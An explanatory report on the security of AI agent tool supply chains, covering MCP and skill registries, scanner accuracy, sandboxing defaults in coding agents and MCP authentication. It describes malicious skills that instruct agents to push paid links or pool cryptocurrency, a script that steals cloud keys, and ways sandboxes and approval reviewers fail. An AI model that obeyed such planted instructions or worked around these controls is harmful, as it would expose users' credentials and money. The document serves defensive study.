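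Giving all software the same scrutiny would waste effort on harmless programs, so *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (Brandes, 2026) proposes stricter checks for programs that receive more power. Brandes scores that power from 0 to 3 and allows direct installation only if three other scores are each at least as high. These measure how exactly the company has identified the program, how well it controls the route the program arrives by, and how quickly it can withdraw the program. Brandes provides no measurements to support the scheme, but it gives a clear answer for a typical MCP server. A server on a developer's laptop, with access to source code and a few secrets, scores 2 for power. If npx fetches the newest version straight from npm, the server scores 1 for identity and 0 for route. To meet the standard, the company would have to pin the server to a specific version, supply it through an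 internal registry and be able to withdraw it quickly, or else give it less access.

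## What do agent tool registries check?

Most installers skip signature checks, so a developer looking for an MCP server or a skill relies heavily on the catalogue's operator to vet it. Operators differ widely in how much they check. The official MCP Registry checks who controls a name, Anthropic reviews the software in its own directory, and ClawHub lets almost anyone upload a skill and then scans it automatically.

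### Listing a server in the official MCP Registry

Suppose a developer has written a weather server and published it on npm. To list it in the official Registry, she goes through four steps:

1. She writes a file called server.json, which gives the server's name, a description, the npm package to download and the instructions for launching it.
2. She proves that she controls the name. A name that begins with io.github and her username requires a login to that GitHub account. A name based on a web domain requires control of the domain, which she can prove through its DNS records or over HTTP.
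3. The Registry looks up the package on npm and checks that its package.json file contains the same server name. Only someone who can publish the package can put the name there.
4. If the names match, the Registry publishes the listing.

The third step varies with the type of package. The Registry looks for the server's name in a PyPI package's README and for a label on a container image. The check is much weaker for MCPB, a format that bundles a server into one downloadable file. According to Model Context Protocol, the file's web address only has to contain the letters "mcp". The developer also supplies a checksum, which the Registry doesn't verify, although agents do before they install the file.

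These checks would not have kept out postmark-mcp, the server that secretly copied users' emails. Its developer controlled the npm package and could have listed it under their own GitHub name. A careful user might have noticed that the name didn't belong to Postmark.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol Registry leave malware scanning to npm, PyPI and other package registries, and to the marketplaces that copy the Registry's data. In their moderation policy, they tell users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". Anyone can report a listing, and the maintainers will remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but they will not remove a server for having security vulnerabilities. They mark a removed server as deleted but normally leave its metadata available, so each marketplace has to notice the change and drop the server too.

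Broken servers are common despite this policy. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly selected 400 npm servers that run locally and tried to start each one once, without credentials. Only 195 (48.8%) responded properly. Another 53 needed credentials, and 150 failed for other reasons. Some of the 150 might have worked on a second attempt, but a listing is still weak evidence that a server runs.

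The Registry has been in preview since its launch in September 2025, and its documentation still warns that data may be reset. The working group's charter, published by Model Context Protocol, gave no date for a stable release in April 2026 and listed its status as "Ideating". By Afsar's count, the number of servers grew from 16,548 on 14 July to 24,135 on 22 August, or about 195 a day. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026) gives 78,140 listings on 5 December, nearly all from the official Registry. Reaching that number would have required growth of more than 500 servers a day, so the site may be counting differently.

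### An ownership check that gave way under load

To check a container image, the Registry must fetch its label from the service that hosts it, such as Docker Hub. These services limit how many requests they answer. Corgea's *MCP Registry* (2026), which reproduces the advisory for the vulnerability CVE-2026-45781, shows that when a host rejected a request because it had received too many, the Registry skipped the ownership check and accepted the listing.

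The programmers deliberately let the Registry accept listings for Docker Hub images when Docker Hub's traffic limit prevented it from completing the check. According to a comment in the code, they put convenience for publishers ahead of strict validation during heavy traffic. For other package types, the Registry rejected a listing if it couldn't complete the check. The gap allowed a publisher to present somebody else's image as the contents of their own server. Ordinary traffic could also open the gap by reaching the limit, without any attacker.

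The maintainers rated the flaw low severity, 3.5 out of 10, because the image stayed unchanged and the false listing could appear only under the publisher's own name. That rating seems fair for the direct harm, but a user looking at a container listing could not tell whether the Registry had checked its ownership or skipped the check because Docker Hub was busy.

### What can change after the check

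A check at publication also goes out of date. Kraishan found that 370 of the 8,900 servers with more than one listed version in August 2026 had moved a remote address to a different host while keeping the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but the protocol doesn't notify agents already using the server, and neither they nor the Registry can tell a routine move from a takeover. At least half of the server listings that changed first did so on the day they were published.

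The Registry does not record tool descriptions, so a server's operator can rewrite them without leaving a trace there. Kraishan recommends that the Registry store every version of these descriptions and that agents ask for consent again when a server moves to a new host.

Older catalogues had a similar problem with links to GitHub. In mid-2025 Li and Gao collected servers from four sites that list MCP servers but mostly leave the code on GitHub. They found 212 listings that pointed to deleted GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register again, and 304 that relied on a redirect from an abandoned account name. Whoever claimed one of these names could have put a different server behind an existing listing, much as with the SlugFest flaw in npm.

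### Curated directories

Anthropic reviews MCP servers, skills and other software before listing them in its directory, and its policy also provides for later reviews. If the weather server's developer applied, she would have to supply contact details, documentation, at least three example prompts and a test account with sample data. She would also have to show that she owns or controls every web service her server connects to. This rule alone should have excluded postmark-mcp, because its developer did not control Postmark's service.

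Several other rules address attacks written in plain language. A tool's description must match what the tool does. The rules also forbid hidden instructions and any that send Claude to an outside source for further instructions. Anthropic also generally excludes whole categories of software, including software that transfers money or cryptocurrency.

Many working MCP servers would need changes to qualify for Anthropic's directory. Anthropic requires annotations, labels that indicate, for example, whether a tool only reads data or can also delete it. In Afsar's random sample, 122 of the 194 working servers that offered any tools had no annotations. A curated directory therefore gives too favourable an impression of the servers outside it.

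If reviewing a server this way took ten minutes, reviewing the 195 servers added to the official Registry each day would take more than 32 hours of work, not counting updates. Anthropic can limit its work by rejecting applicants and by making them prepare the documentation and test account. However, its policy sets no schedule for later reviews, and operators can change a remote server at any time after approval.

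### How ClawHub screens a skill

After the ClawHavoc campaign of early 2026, ClawHub added VirusTotal, a service that runs files through about 70 antivirus engines, and ClawScan, an automated reviewer. Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, in *ClawHub Security Signals*, describe the process as it stood on 31 May 2026:

1. The publisher uploads a folder or links to its source.
2. Three scanners examine it. VirusTotal looks for known malware, a set of fixed rules looks for suspicious patterns such as exposed passwords, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses what the instructions would allow an agent to do.
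3. ClawScan, which uses a language model, considers these results along with information about the skill's origin. It then labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.
4. ClawHub adds a summary called a skill card and publishes the skill. A signing step was planned.

Of the 67,453 skills in Koc and colleagues' dataset, ClawScan labelled 41,743 clean, 25,504 suspicious and 206 malicious. ClawHub blocks downloads of skills it flags as malicious. The suspicious label, which covers more than a third of the skills, is a recommendation to review a skill before trusting it. In terms of the four steps of adoption, ClawHub checked nearly every skill and enforced the result for 0.3% of them.

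Unit 42 examined the marketplace between February and May 2026, after VirusTotal and ClawScan were in place, and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Three installed password-stealing malware on Macs. Two of these posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and used the same fake prerequisite as hundreds of ClawHavoc skills. One of the two had received a "Pass", and the other had no verdict. Users could download the third before ClawScan had finished reviewing it. ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

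The other two skills made money by directing the agent's behaviour. One offered advice on banks and brokerages but told the agent to recommend products through links that paid the publisher. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to promote a new token, which the operator bought first at the lowest price. An antivirus engine would find little to flag in skills like these, because the harm lies in the instructions' purpose. Anthropic's ban on software that moves money would have excluded the token scheme without anyone having to prove fraud.

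Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so the screening's failure rate can't be calculated from these five. But they show that ClawHub could miss a method that researchers had described publicly three months earlier.

### Why ClawHub's scanners disagree

At least one of ClawHub's three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, over half the dataset. For 81.9% of these, only one scanner raised an alarm. Just 468 skills, or 0.69% of the dataset, were flagged by all three. Even the two scanners that agreed most had only 10.4% of their combined alarms in common.

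The scanners share few alarms partly because SkillSpector flagged far more skills than the others did: 32,856, compared with 5,225 for VirusTotal and 4,434 for the fixed rules. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that the fixed rules caught, the two would have agreed on only 13.5% of the skills that either flagged. It actually flagged 79% of the skills that the fixed rules caught, but this is weak evidence of agreement because SkillSpector flags about half of all skills. Koc and colleagues found that no pair of scanners agreed much more often than chance would predict.

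The scanners also look for different things. A SkillSpector alarm often means that a skill has a lot of power, which can be legitimate. One skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer received the maximum risk score of 100, but ClawScan labelled it clean because the skill disclosed what it did.

Koc and colleagues also report that VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills and SkillSpector only 14. They take this as evidence that the two scanners specialise in different threats. However, SkillSpector returned results for only 14 of the 206 malicious skills and flagged all 14. The figures don't show how many of the other 192 it would have missed.

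The published dataset can't establish which scanner is right. Its labels come from ClawScan, which saw the scanners' results before deciding, and it contains no human verdicts to compare the labels with.

### How accurate are the scanners?

Measuring accuracy requires skills that people have already judged, and people disagree too. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, re-examined the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious. They found clear malicious intent in only 95. They considered 34 benign and the other 28 either risky or impossible to judge. By this stricter standard, the share of malicious skills in Liu and colleagues' collection would fall from 0.16% to about 0.1%.

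Yang and colleagues then tested six scanners, four of which skill marketplaces use. The best of those four, Cisco's skill-scanner running on the language model Qwen3.6, missed 4.9% of malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of benign ones. The marketplace SkillMD uses this scanner, but ClawHub doesn't. A community tool called skill-vetter, which no marketplace had adopted, missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of benign ones.

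The choice of language model can matter as much as the choice of scanner. ClawHub now also uses AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent. It scored 0.79 with Qwen3.6 but 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4 on the skills from Liu and colleagues. Scores run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed attacks and false alarms.

Newer scanners may do better. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) introduces a scanner that wrongly flagged 7.06% of harmless skills on one benchmark and 1.20% on another in its developers' own tests. On the first benchmark, about 97% of its alarms were correct, but most of the skills there were malicious. In a real marketplace nearly all skills are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

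The table applies these results to an imaginary marketplace of 100,000 skills, 300 of them malicious. This is about the share ClawScan labelled malicious on ClawHub.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, out of 300 | Harmless skills flagged, out of 99,700 | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's skill-scanner | 285 | 17,747 | 1.6% |
| skill-vetter | 279 | 6,281 | 4.3% |
| Scanner from *Scan Before You Install*, first benchmark | 285 | 7,039 | 3.9% |
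| The same scanner, second benchmark | 273 | 1,196 | 18.6% |

With any of these scanners, a marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would reject at least four benign skills for each malicious one, though the actual numbers would depend on how closely its skills resemble those in the tests.

Scanners for MCP servers have similar problems. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, built MCPZoo, a collection of 64,611 different servers, and got more than 37,000 of them running for testing. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, too many for the rating to help users choose between them. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. The scanners' results were also inconsistent with one another.

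Scanners can also miss most malicious servers. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested the scanner mcp-scan on 120 malicious servers covering 12 kinds of attack. The scanner detected four of the servers, all of which had malicious instructions in their tool descriptions. The test is over a year old, and the researchers wrote the attacks themselves, so it is weak evidence of how today's scanners would handle real malware.

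### The cost of a false alarm

Many false alarms occur because useful skills do things that malware also does. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) reports that a scan of the research skill library of the same name found critical problems in 11 skills. Eight of the 11 openly named a setting that appeared to hold a credential, such as an API key. The library's maintainers had already found that these alarms usually occur because a skill reads its own API key to call its own service. A skill that steals keys would also read a key and contact a server, so the scanner has to determine whose key it is and whether the user would expect it to be sent to that server.

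Other alarms come from very broad rules. *SkillSecurer* (2026) compared three security companies' audits of 954 popular skills on skills.sh and found that Snyk flagged 326, Gen 68 and Socket 58. For 169 of the skills Snyk flagged, the only warning was that the skill exposed the agent to outside content, which is true of any skill that reads web pages. Without this rule and another about outside dependencies, Snyk would have flagged 61.

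A person can sort out such cases, but there can be thousands to review. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent searched about 19,000 MCP servers and reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent removed obvious mistakes, leaving just over 15,000. The researchers then took a random sample of 2,287 of these, used a third agent to narrow it to 438, and reviewed those by hand. At the same rate, the full 15,000 would have left nearly 2,900 reports for people to read.

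Package registry administrators want a scanner to raise almost no false alarms before they let it block anything. *After the Party* (2026), a study of ClawHub, cites earlier research in which the tested scanners failed to meet this standard. ClawHub blocks very few skills and labels many as suspicious. This avoids shutting out honest publishers, but it leaves the hard cases to users, who have less time and information than the registry. If more than a third of skills carry a warning, many users will probably stop reading the warnings.

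Better instructions for the scanners could reduce the problem. Yang and colleagues found that scanners often flagged sensitive operations without considering the skill's purpose, and that some recognised real attacks but rated them too minor to block. After they revised skill-vetter's instructions to address these mistakes, its average score rose in eight of nine tests, by up to 22.7 percentage points.

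### Reading a listing, a badge or a download count

A listing in the official Registry is reasonable evidence that the publisher controlled the name on the day of publication. For most package types, it also shows that the package named the same server. A listing in Anthropic's directory means the software passed a review under much stricter rules. Neither listing guarantees that a remote server still behaves as it did when somebody checked it.

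A "Pass" badge, such as the TrojanPony malware had on skills.sh, means only that one scanner, with a particular model and set of rules, found too little to flag. The badge is stronger evidence of safety if the scanner rarely misses that kind of attack, but registries seldom display how often it does. A missing badge is also hard to interpret. In Yang and colleagues' survey, SkillsMP and skills.rest had no scanner, so harmless and malicious skills would look the same there.

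Popularity is a poor substitute for a security check. Kraishan compared the GitHub stars of 14,353 MCP servers with the weaknesses that a scanner found in their code, and found almost no correlation. Popular servers tend to have more code, which gives a scanner more to flag. Among servers of similar size and age, those with more stars had fewer serious findings, but users can't easily make that comparison from a star count. Kraishan also checked some of the scanner's findings by hand and found that 44% of those were wrong.

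Download counts can also mislead because they cover every install of the package that a listing names, whatever the reason for the install. AgentMarketIndex ranks a listing called color-space seventh among all MCP servers, with 3.5 million installs in 30 days, but notes that the package is a general-purpose library that other software installs for reasons unrelated to MCP. Two of Amazon's servers have the same count, 1,289,880, presumably because both listings name the same package. The site could not find a download count for 53,334 of the 78,140 listings.

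## How widely are agents confined when they run?

Registries and installers let some malicious software through, and the damage depends on what that software can reach while it runs. Agent makers limit this access in several ways, such as asking the user to approve commands or running the software on a separate machine that holds nothing worth stealing. Their defaults differ widely, so two developers who install the same malicious skill in different agents may not be equally exposed.

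### One theft against each control

Suppose the PDF skill described earlier includes a script called fill_form.py. The script fills in forms, but it also reads the file where Amazon's cloud tools store the developer's access key and sends the key to an attacker's server. A control can stop the theft when the script starts, when it reads the file, or when it sends the key.

With an approval prompt, the agent shows the developer the command it wants to run, such as "python fill_form.py", and waits for her decision. Nothing in that command looks wrong, so she would have to open the script to find the code that steals the key. The key is safe if she refuses, but if she approves, the script runs with all her permissions.

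Allowlists name the commands or tools that an agent may run without user approval. A list that blocked everything else would stop a Python script only if it left out Python, which most developers who work with Python would include. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* reports that users' lists were often too broad. Some allowed zsh, which can run any other command, and even allowing find, a command that locates files, gave the agent more power than intended.

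Some agents can pass approval decisions to a second model. In Codex, a user can send approval requests to a reviewer agent, which checks for data theft, destructive actions and attempts to find credentials. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex blocks the action if the review itself fails. Using a model avoids the problem of people tiring of repeated prompts, but a model can also misjudge a script, as a person can.

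An operating-system sandbox limits the running process regardless of what the model or the user believed about the command. With Claude Code's sandbox switched on and its other settings unchanged, fill_form.py can still read the key, because sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including credential files. But the list of permitted internet addresses starts empty, so the script can't send the key unless the connection is approved. In the ordinary manual mode, the user sees a prompt naming the attacker's server, which is far more informative than one showing "python fill_form.py".

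A sandbox needs to limit access to both files and the network. Anthropic explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out SSH keys, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and then reach the network. Even with both limits, an attacker can send stolen data to a permitted site. Claude Code's sandbox checks the site's name but, by default, doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. The Nx malware posted stolen passwords to GitHub, which many developers would have permitted.

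A container keeps a program from reaching any of the user's files that she hasn't shared with it. If a developer shares her project folder but not her home directory, a malicious script in the container can't steal the keys stored there. Containers can usually still reach the internet unless someone adds a firewall. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a development container with Codex's own sandbox turned off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the Codex login.

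Containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the computer they run on. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so malware that exploits a flaw in that kernel still faces another barrier before it reaches the laptop. But if the developer copied her cloud key into the virtual machine because the agent needed it, the malware can still read the key.

Codex's cloud version deals with this by making configured secrets available only during a setup phase, when it installs dependencies with internet access. It then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user enables internet access. If the agent ran fill_form.py at that point, the script would find no configured secrets and, with internet access off, couldn't send data out. A malicious install script could still steal the secrets, because it would run during setup, when both the secrets and the internet are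 available.

To control calls to remote MCP servers as well, a company can put a gateway between its agents and their tools. Every tool call passes through the gateway, which can block certain tools or calls that contain what looks like a cloud key. Brandes lists gateways among the controls forming around MCP. A gateway wouldn't stop fill_form.py, because the script contacts the attacker directly instead of making a tool call.

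### What the main coding agents confine by default

Three widely used coding agents each handle shell commands (commands run in a terminal) differently. The entries for Codex and Cursor are based on their documentation from mid-2026.

| Agent | Shell commands, with no settings changed | Network access for those commands | Local MCP servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No sandbox; commands that no rule allows need approval | Unrestricted once approved | Run outside the sandbox even when it is on |
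| Codex | Sandboxed, with writing limited to the project and temporary folders | Off | Calls to tools labelled destructive need approval |
| Cursor | Sandboxed if the command works within the limits, otherwise reviewed by a model | Limited; a command that needs full access goes to the model | The user approves each connection; the shell sandbox does not cover calls |

Codex is the strictest for local work. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex's limits also apply to programs that a command starts, such as Git, package managers and test runners. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, now also sandboxes the agent's terminal and web-fetching tool by default, and forbids network requests and writing outside the project.

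Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a default mode, Auto-review, in which calls on the allowlist run immediately and other shell commands run in the sandbox where possible. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that can allow the call, direct the agent to try another approach, or prompt the user. A command that fails because of the sandbox can run again outside it if the classifier allows it.

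Cursor's documentation was inconsistent about this default. Tech Dev Notes' *Newly documented features* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, lists Auto-review as the default on 23 June. A copy of Cursor's security page that Tech Dev Notes published three days later still listed user approval of terminal commands as the default. That page also describes the run modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

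Claude Code's sandbox confines shell commands but not local MCP servers, which run with the user's full access. If the attacker put the code from fill_form.py into a local MCP server instead, it could steal the key even with the sandbox on, although the sandbox would have stopped the skill. Anthropic's *How we approach security* describes a trust check the first time a user adds an MCP server, but Claude Code skips it in non-interactive runs. To confine the server as well, the user has to run the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or the separate Anthropic sandbox program.

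Codex's approval rule for MCP tools has a different weakness because it relies on labels written by the server's author. Codex always asks for approval before calling a tool labeled "destructive", but the author of a malicious server has no reason to add that label. Most of the working servers in Afsar's random sample had no labels at all.

A shell sandbox covers a skill's scripts because they run as shell commands. But the skill's written instructions can also lead the agent to use other tools, and Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead of the sandbox's limits. Fake prerequisites that users install themselves are outside any agent's sandbox.

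### Sandboxes that open at the wrong moment

Installing a package requires network access, and malicious packages often attack during installation. By default, Codex requires developers to approve commands that need the network. They can also turn on network access in the sandbox settings, but this opens the whole internet unless they turn on another feature that limits connections to chosen sites. Claude Code's sandbox requires separate approval for each new site, so a developer can allow npm's registry and still refuse an unknown server that an install script tries to contact. Codex is therefore safer by default, but Claude Code gives finer control during installation if its sandbox is turned on.

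An agent can also run unsandboxed without the user intending it. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, and its Linux sandbox needs two extra programs. If either is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands unsandboxed, even if the user has turned the sandbox on. Codex shows a warning at startup when the program its Linux sandbox needs is missing or cannot work.

Anthropic lets administrators require Claude Code's sandbox for every developer, make Claude Code refuse to start without it, and stop the agent from retrying blocked commands outside it. A company enforces confinement only if it uses settings like these. Developers can still run their own commands in a terminal without any sandbox.

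### How many companies confine their agents?

The available figures on companies come from surveys, so they reflect what respondents believe about their employer's systems. VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* reports a June 2026 survey of 107 companies, each with more than 100 employees. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 30% said they isolate their highest-risk agents in sandboxes, 47% reported monitoring, and 49% said they enforce limited permissions while agents run.

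VentureBeat also reports isolation at 20% of companies with over 1,000 employees, compared with 35% of smaller ones. But the survey included only about 36 of these large companies, so the 20% represents about seven. If five more had said yes, the gap would have almost disappeared. The companies also chose to take part, and VentureBeat describes the results as a directional signal.

The wording could lead the survey to overstate or understate how many companies confine their agents. Each company decided which of its agents were high-risk, so a company that isolates one customer-service agent could answer yes while its developers run coding agents with full access to their laptops. Another company might answer no because the manager who filled in the survey didn't know that its developers all use Codex with its default sandbox.

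VentureBeat's *Four of five enterprises that secured AI agent identities still can't contain* reports a lower figure from a later survey, in which 18% of companies isolated high-risk agents, 65% enforced permissions and 8% did both. Many companies are unlikely to have dismantled their sandboxes within a few months, so the difference more likely comes from a different mix of respondents. The two surveys are therefore better evidence that roughly a fifth to a third of companies isolate agents than that isolation has declined.

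Human approval isn't making up for the lack of sandboxing. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off and that only 49% can audit every action. If that 70% held for the companies in VentureBeat's June survey, at least 40% of them would let some agents act without sign-off and also have no sandbox for their riskiest agents. This is a rough indication at best, because the two groups of respondents may differ and an agent that acts alone might only be doing low-risk work such as sorting emails.

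Some companies rely on detecting trouble and then reacting. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* describes a survey in which 32% of respondents said they could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes. The survey covered 202 IT and security leaders, and the security company Cequence was a research partner, according to TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds*. Even those 32% would probably react too slowly to stop fill_form.py, which can send a key in less than a second.

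Agent makers could collect better evidence. OpenAI uses logs from its own staff's copies of Codex to see which MCP servers employees use and how the network sandbox behaves. Customers can collect similar logs, but this logging is off by default. A count of sessions that ran with a sandbox, by agent and operating system, would be much more informative than another survey of managers.

### Why people leave agents unconfined

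Approval prompts are easy to introduce because they need no special support from the operating system, but they wear users out. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, reports that Cursor users stop inspecting requests carefully as requests accumulate. The problem gets worse when an engineer runs several agents at once and has to switch between their prompts. This is a company's account of its own users rather than a measured rate, but it fits how people treat other repeated warnings.

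Sandboxes are partly an answer to this fatigue. Cursor says sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones (The Bitcoin Street Journal, *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows*, 2026). In Anthropic's internal testing, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Neither figure measures how many customers use a sandbox or how many attacks one has stopped, but fewer interruptions give developers a reason besides security to turn it on.

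Sandboxes are convenient because they reduce approval prompts. In its auto-allow mode, Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without asking, and Docker's sandbox for Cursor skips approval prompts by default. Skipping prompts is reasonable if everything dangerous is inside the sandbox. In Claude Code, however, MCP servers are outside it, and a developer who gets used to working without interruptions may pay less attention to the occasional prompt about one.

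Sandboxes also break ordinary work. Anthropic warns that plain SSH and most database drivers can't connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even to a permitted address, because they don't use the proxy that handles the sandbox's network traffic. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, a default security policy blocks the program that creates the sandbox until an administrator adds an exception. In May 2026, users on the Cursor forum reported sandboxes that failed to start, couldn't look up internet addresses or made a common search tool hang.

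When a build fails for one of these reasons, the quickest fix is often to run the command outside the sandbox. Claude Code lets users exempt particular commands permanently, and Anthropic advises them to keep each exemption narrow. Exempting every Docker command, for instance, lets all of them run with the user's full access. Permitting one more folder or site is safer, but the user has to work out which one the command needed.

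A harder obstacle is that agents need some of the access that confinement removes. The blog 12 Grams of Carbon argues that people want agents that are highly autonomous, easy to set up and secure, but can have only two of the three. Its example of a secure and autonomous option is an isolated service that takes a month to build. Default sandboxes like Codex's weaken this argument for work inside one project folder, but it remains persuasive for agents that have to read email, query a live database or deploy software to the cloud.

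Claude Code offers partial protection for credentials. A user can set the sandbox to mask a credential, so that commands receive only a placeholder. When a command sends a request to an approved site, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real credential. If fill_form.py read a masked key and somehow sent it to the attacker, the attacker would receive only the placeholder. The script could still misuse the key at approved sites while it was running. The user also has to name each credential to mask, because Claude Code has no built-in list.

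## How do agents and tool servers prove who they are?

Once a credential leaks, confinement no longer protects it, and the damage depends on what it gives access to, how long it stays valid and whether the service that receives it checks anything else. Agents complicate this because a single request often passes through several programs, each with its own credential.

### Three relations in one request

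Suppose a developer asks her agent to tidy the project notes she keeps in Notion, an online workspace. The agent calls a remote MCP server, which calls Notion to change the notes.

There is usually no login between the developer and her agent. The agent runs under her account on the laptop, so the computer can't distinguish its actions from hers. An agent that works overnight on a company's server has no user present, so it needs its own identity. Model Context Protocol (2025) lets an agent obtain a token either on behalf of a person who logs in or on its own behalf, for example to check the stock in a particular shop.

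An MCP server must establish who is calling and what that caller may do. The agent must also check that it has reached the right server, which it mostly does through the secure connection to the server's web address.

An MCP server that connects an agent to Notion needs a second credential to access Notion. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server that authenticates the agent, then uses a separate Notion token to act for the user.

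A secure login on one connection does not secure the next, so a server that checks every caller carefully may still use its own broad access for the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding by Huang and colleagues that MCP servers commonly reuse a stored login for later tool calls without checking who made them.

### Keys, tokens and workload identities

A static credential takes the least work to set up. The developer copies an API key from a service's website into a settings file, and the agent sends it with every request.

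OAuth lets her approve an agent's access without giving it her password or a permanent key. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the procedure for remote servers, which in simplified form has six steps:

1. The agent sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points the agent to an authorisation server, the service that handles logins. It should also name the scopes, or permissions, that the request needs.
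2. The agent identifies itself to the authorisation server and opens the developer's browser there. Its request names the MCP server it wants to use and includes a fingerprint of a random secret that the agent keeps to itself.
3. The developer logs in and approves the permissions.
4. The authorisation server sends a one-time code back to the agent through the browser.
5. The agent exchanges the code, together with the random secret, for an access token. A thief who intercepted only the code couldn't make this exchange. Developers know this safeguard as PKCE.
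6. The agent attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks that the token is valid and intended for that server.

A token for reading files doesn't allow the agent to write them. If the agent later tries to write a file, the server should refuse the request and name the missing scope so that the agent can ask for it. The MCP server must not pass the agent's token on to other services, so it needs a separate token for Notion. An agent may also receive a refresh token, a longer-lived credential it can use to get new access tokens without another login.

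Workload identity replaces a stored secret with evidence about the running program. SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, typically relies on a small helper program on each machine. The helper checks details of the process requesting an identity, such as the account or container it runs in, and gives it a short-lived certificate or token. Cloud companies offer a similar system, in which a program on a rented server contacts the metadata service at a special local address and receives a short-lived token for whatever the customer has allowed it to do.

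| What the thief has | What it opens | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Everything the key permits | Until somebody revokes it |
| OAuth access token | The approved scopes at one server, if that server checks whom the token is for | Until it expires |
| OAuth refresh token | New access tokens with the same scopes | Until it expires or somebody revokes it |
| Workload token | Whatever the program may do | Until it expires |
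| Control of the machine itself | The same, with new tokens on request | Until the owner removes the intruder |

The last row describes the attack on Microsoft's agent-framework, in which the malware requested new tokens from Azure using the infected machine's identity. Short token lifetimes still help here. Once the owner has removed the malware, the attacker can't get more tokens, and the stolen ones expire even if nobody knows about them, whereas a stolen static key would keep working. But one valid token may be enough to copy a database or create a new administrator account, and letting the token expire would not undo either.

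An attacker may not need malware on the machine to get cloud credentials. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes epwforge, a document-processing MCP server with a tool that fetched any web address it received. Padilla pointed the tool at Amazon's metadata service. The reply took 11.9 seconds, against 0.3 seconds in a baseline test, and Padilla concludes that the server could reach the service and therefore its cloud credentials. The delay is weak evidence, because the metadata service normally answers at once and a long wait can also mean that the connection failed. The fix restricted the tool to approved sites, which is sensible whatever caused the delay.

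### Five versions of the protocol, with login still optional

The first version of the Model Context Protocol, released in November 2024, required no authentication. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the protocol's origins as a way to connect programs on one computer. The March 2025 revision introduced OAuth 2.1, an updated version of the OAuth authorization standard.

Under the Model Context Protocol, authorisation is "OPTIONAL" and remote servers that support it "SHOULD" follow the procedure, although Zhou and colleagues call OAuth mandatory from that point. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (November 2025) and the July 2026 revision keep both words. An operator can therefore let anyone on the internet use a server and still follow the protocol.

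| Version | Main change to login | Is login required? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None | No |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE; automatic registration of agents recommended | No |
| June 2025 | Each token tied to one server, which has to check this | No |
| November 2025 | Agents preferably identify themselves by a web address | No |
| July 2026 | Agents check who issued a login code; automatic registration deprecated | No |

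The July 2026 revision was still current in September, according to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software. WorkOS adds, without giving a count, that many implementations still omit two of the June 2025 requirements: naming the intended server when requesting a token, and checking that name when the token arrives. Without these checks, a dishonest server could use a token it has received to access another server.

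The check on who issued a code addresses a related attack. An agent may deal with dozens of servers, each with its own authorisation server, and a malicious one could trick the agent into sending it a code that an honest authorisation server issued. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that such attacks are more common where one client connects to many servers. Agents must now compare the issuer's name with the one they expected, but if an authorisation server neither supplies its name nor advertises that it does, the agent continues anyway. A later version should close this gap.

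Automatic registration lets an agent register with an authorisation server it has not used before. The protocol's preferred method is now for an agent to identify itself by a web address where its maker publishes a description of it, including where login codes may be sent. Attackers could publish such descriptions too, but only at an address they control. Automatic registration still works, but Model Context Protocol (2026) has announced its removal without giving a date.

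The Model Context Protocol advises against using the OAuth procedure for local servers, which should instead take credentials from the environment, meaning the settings a program receives when it starts. These credentials are often API keys stored in configuration files, which are among the first places that credential-stealing malware searches. Adopting OAuth on every remote server would not remove these keys.

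### What scans of public servers found

Zhou and colleagues searched FOFA and Shodan, two catalogues of internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. They checked 100 of these by hand and found that one was not an MCP server.

Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without a credential. Another 2,312 (29.00%) required a static token or API key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

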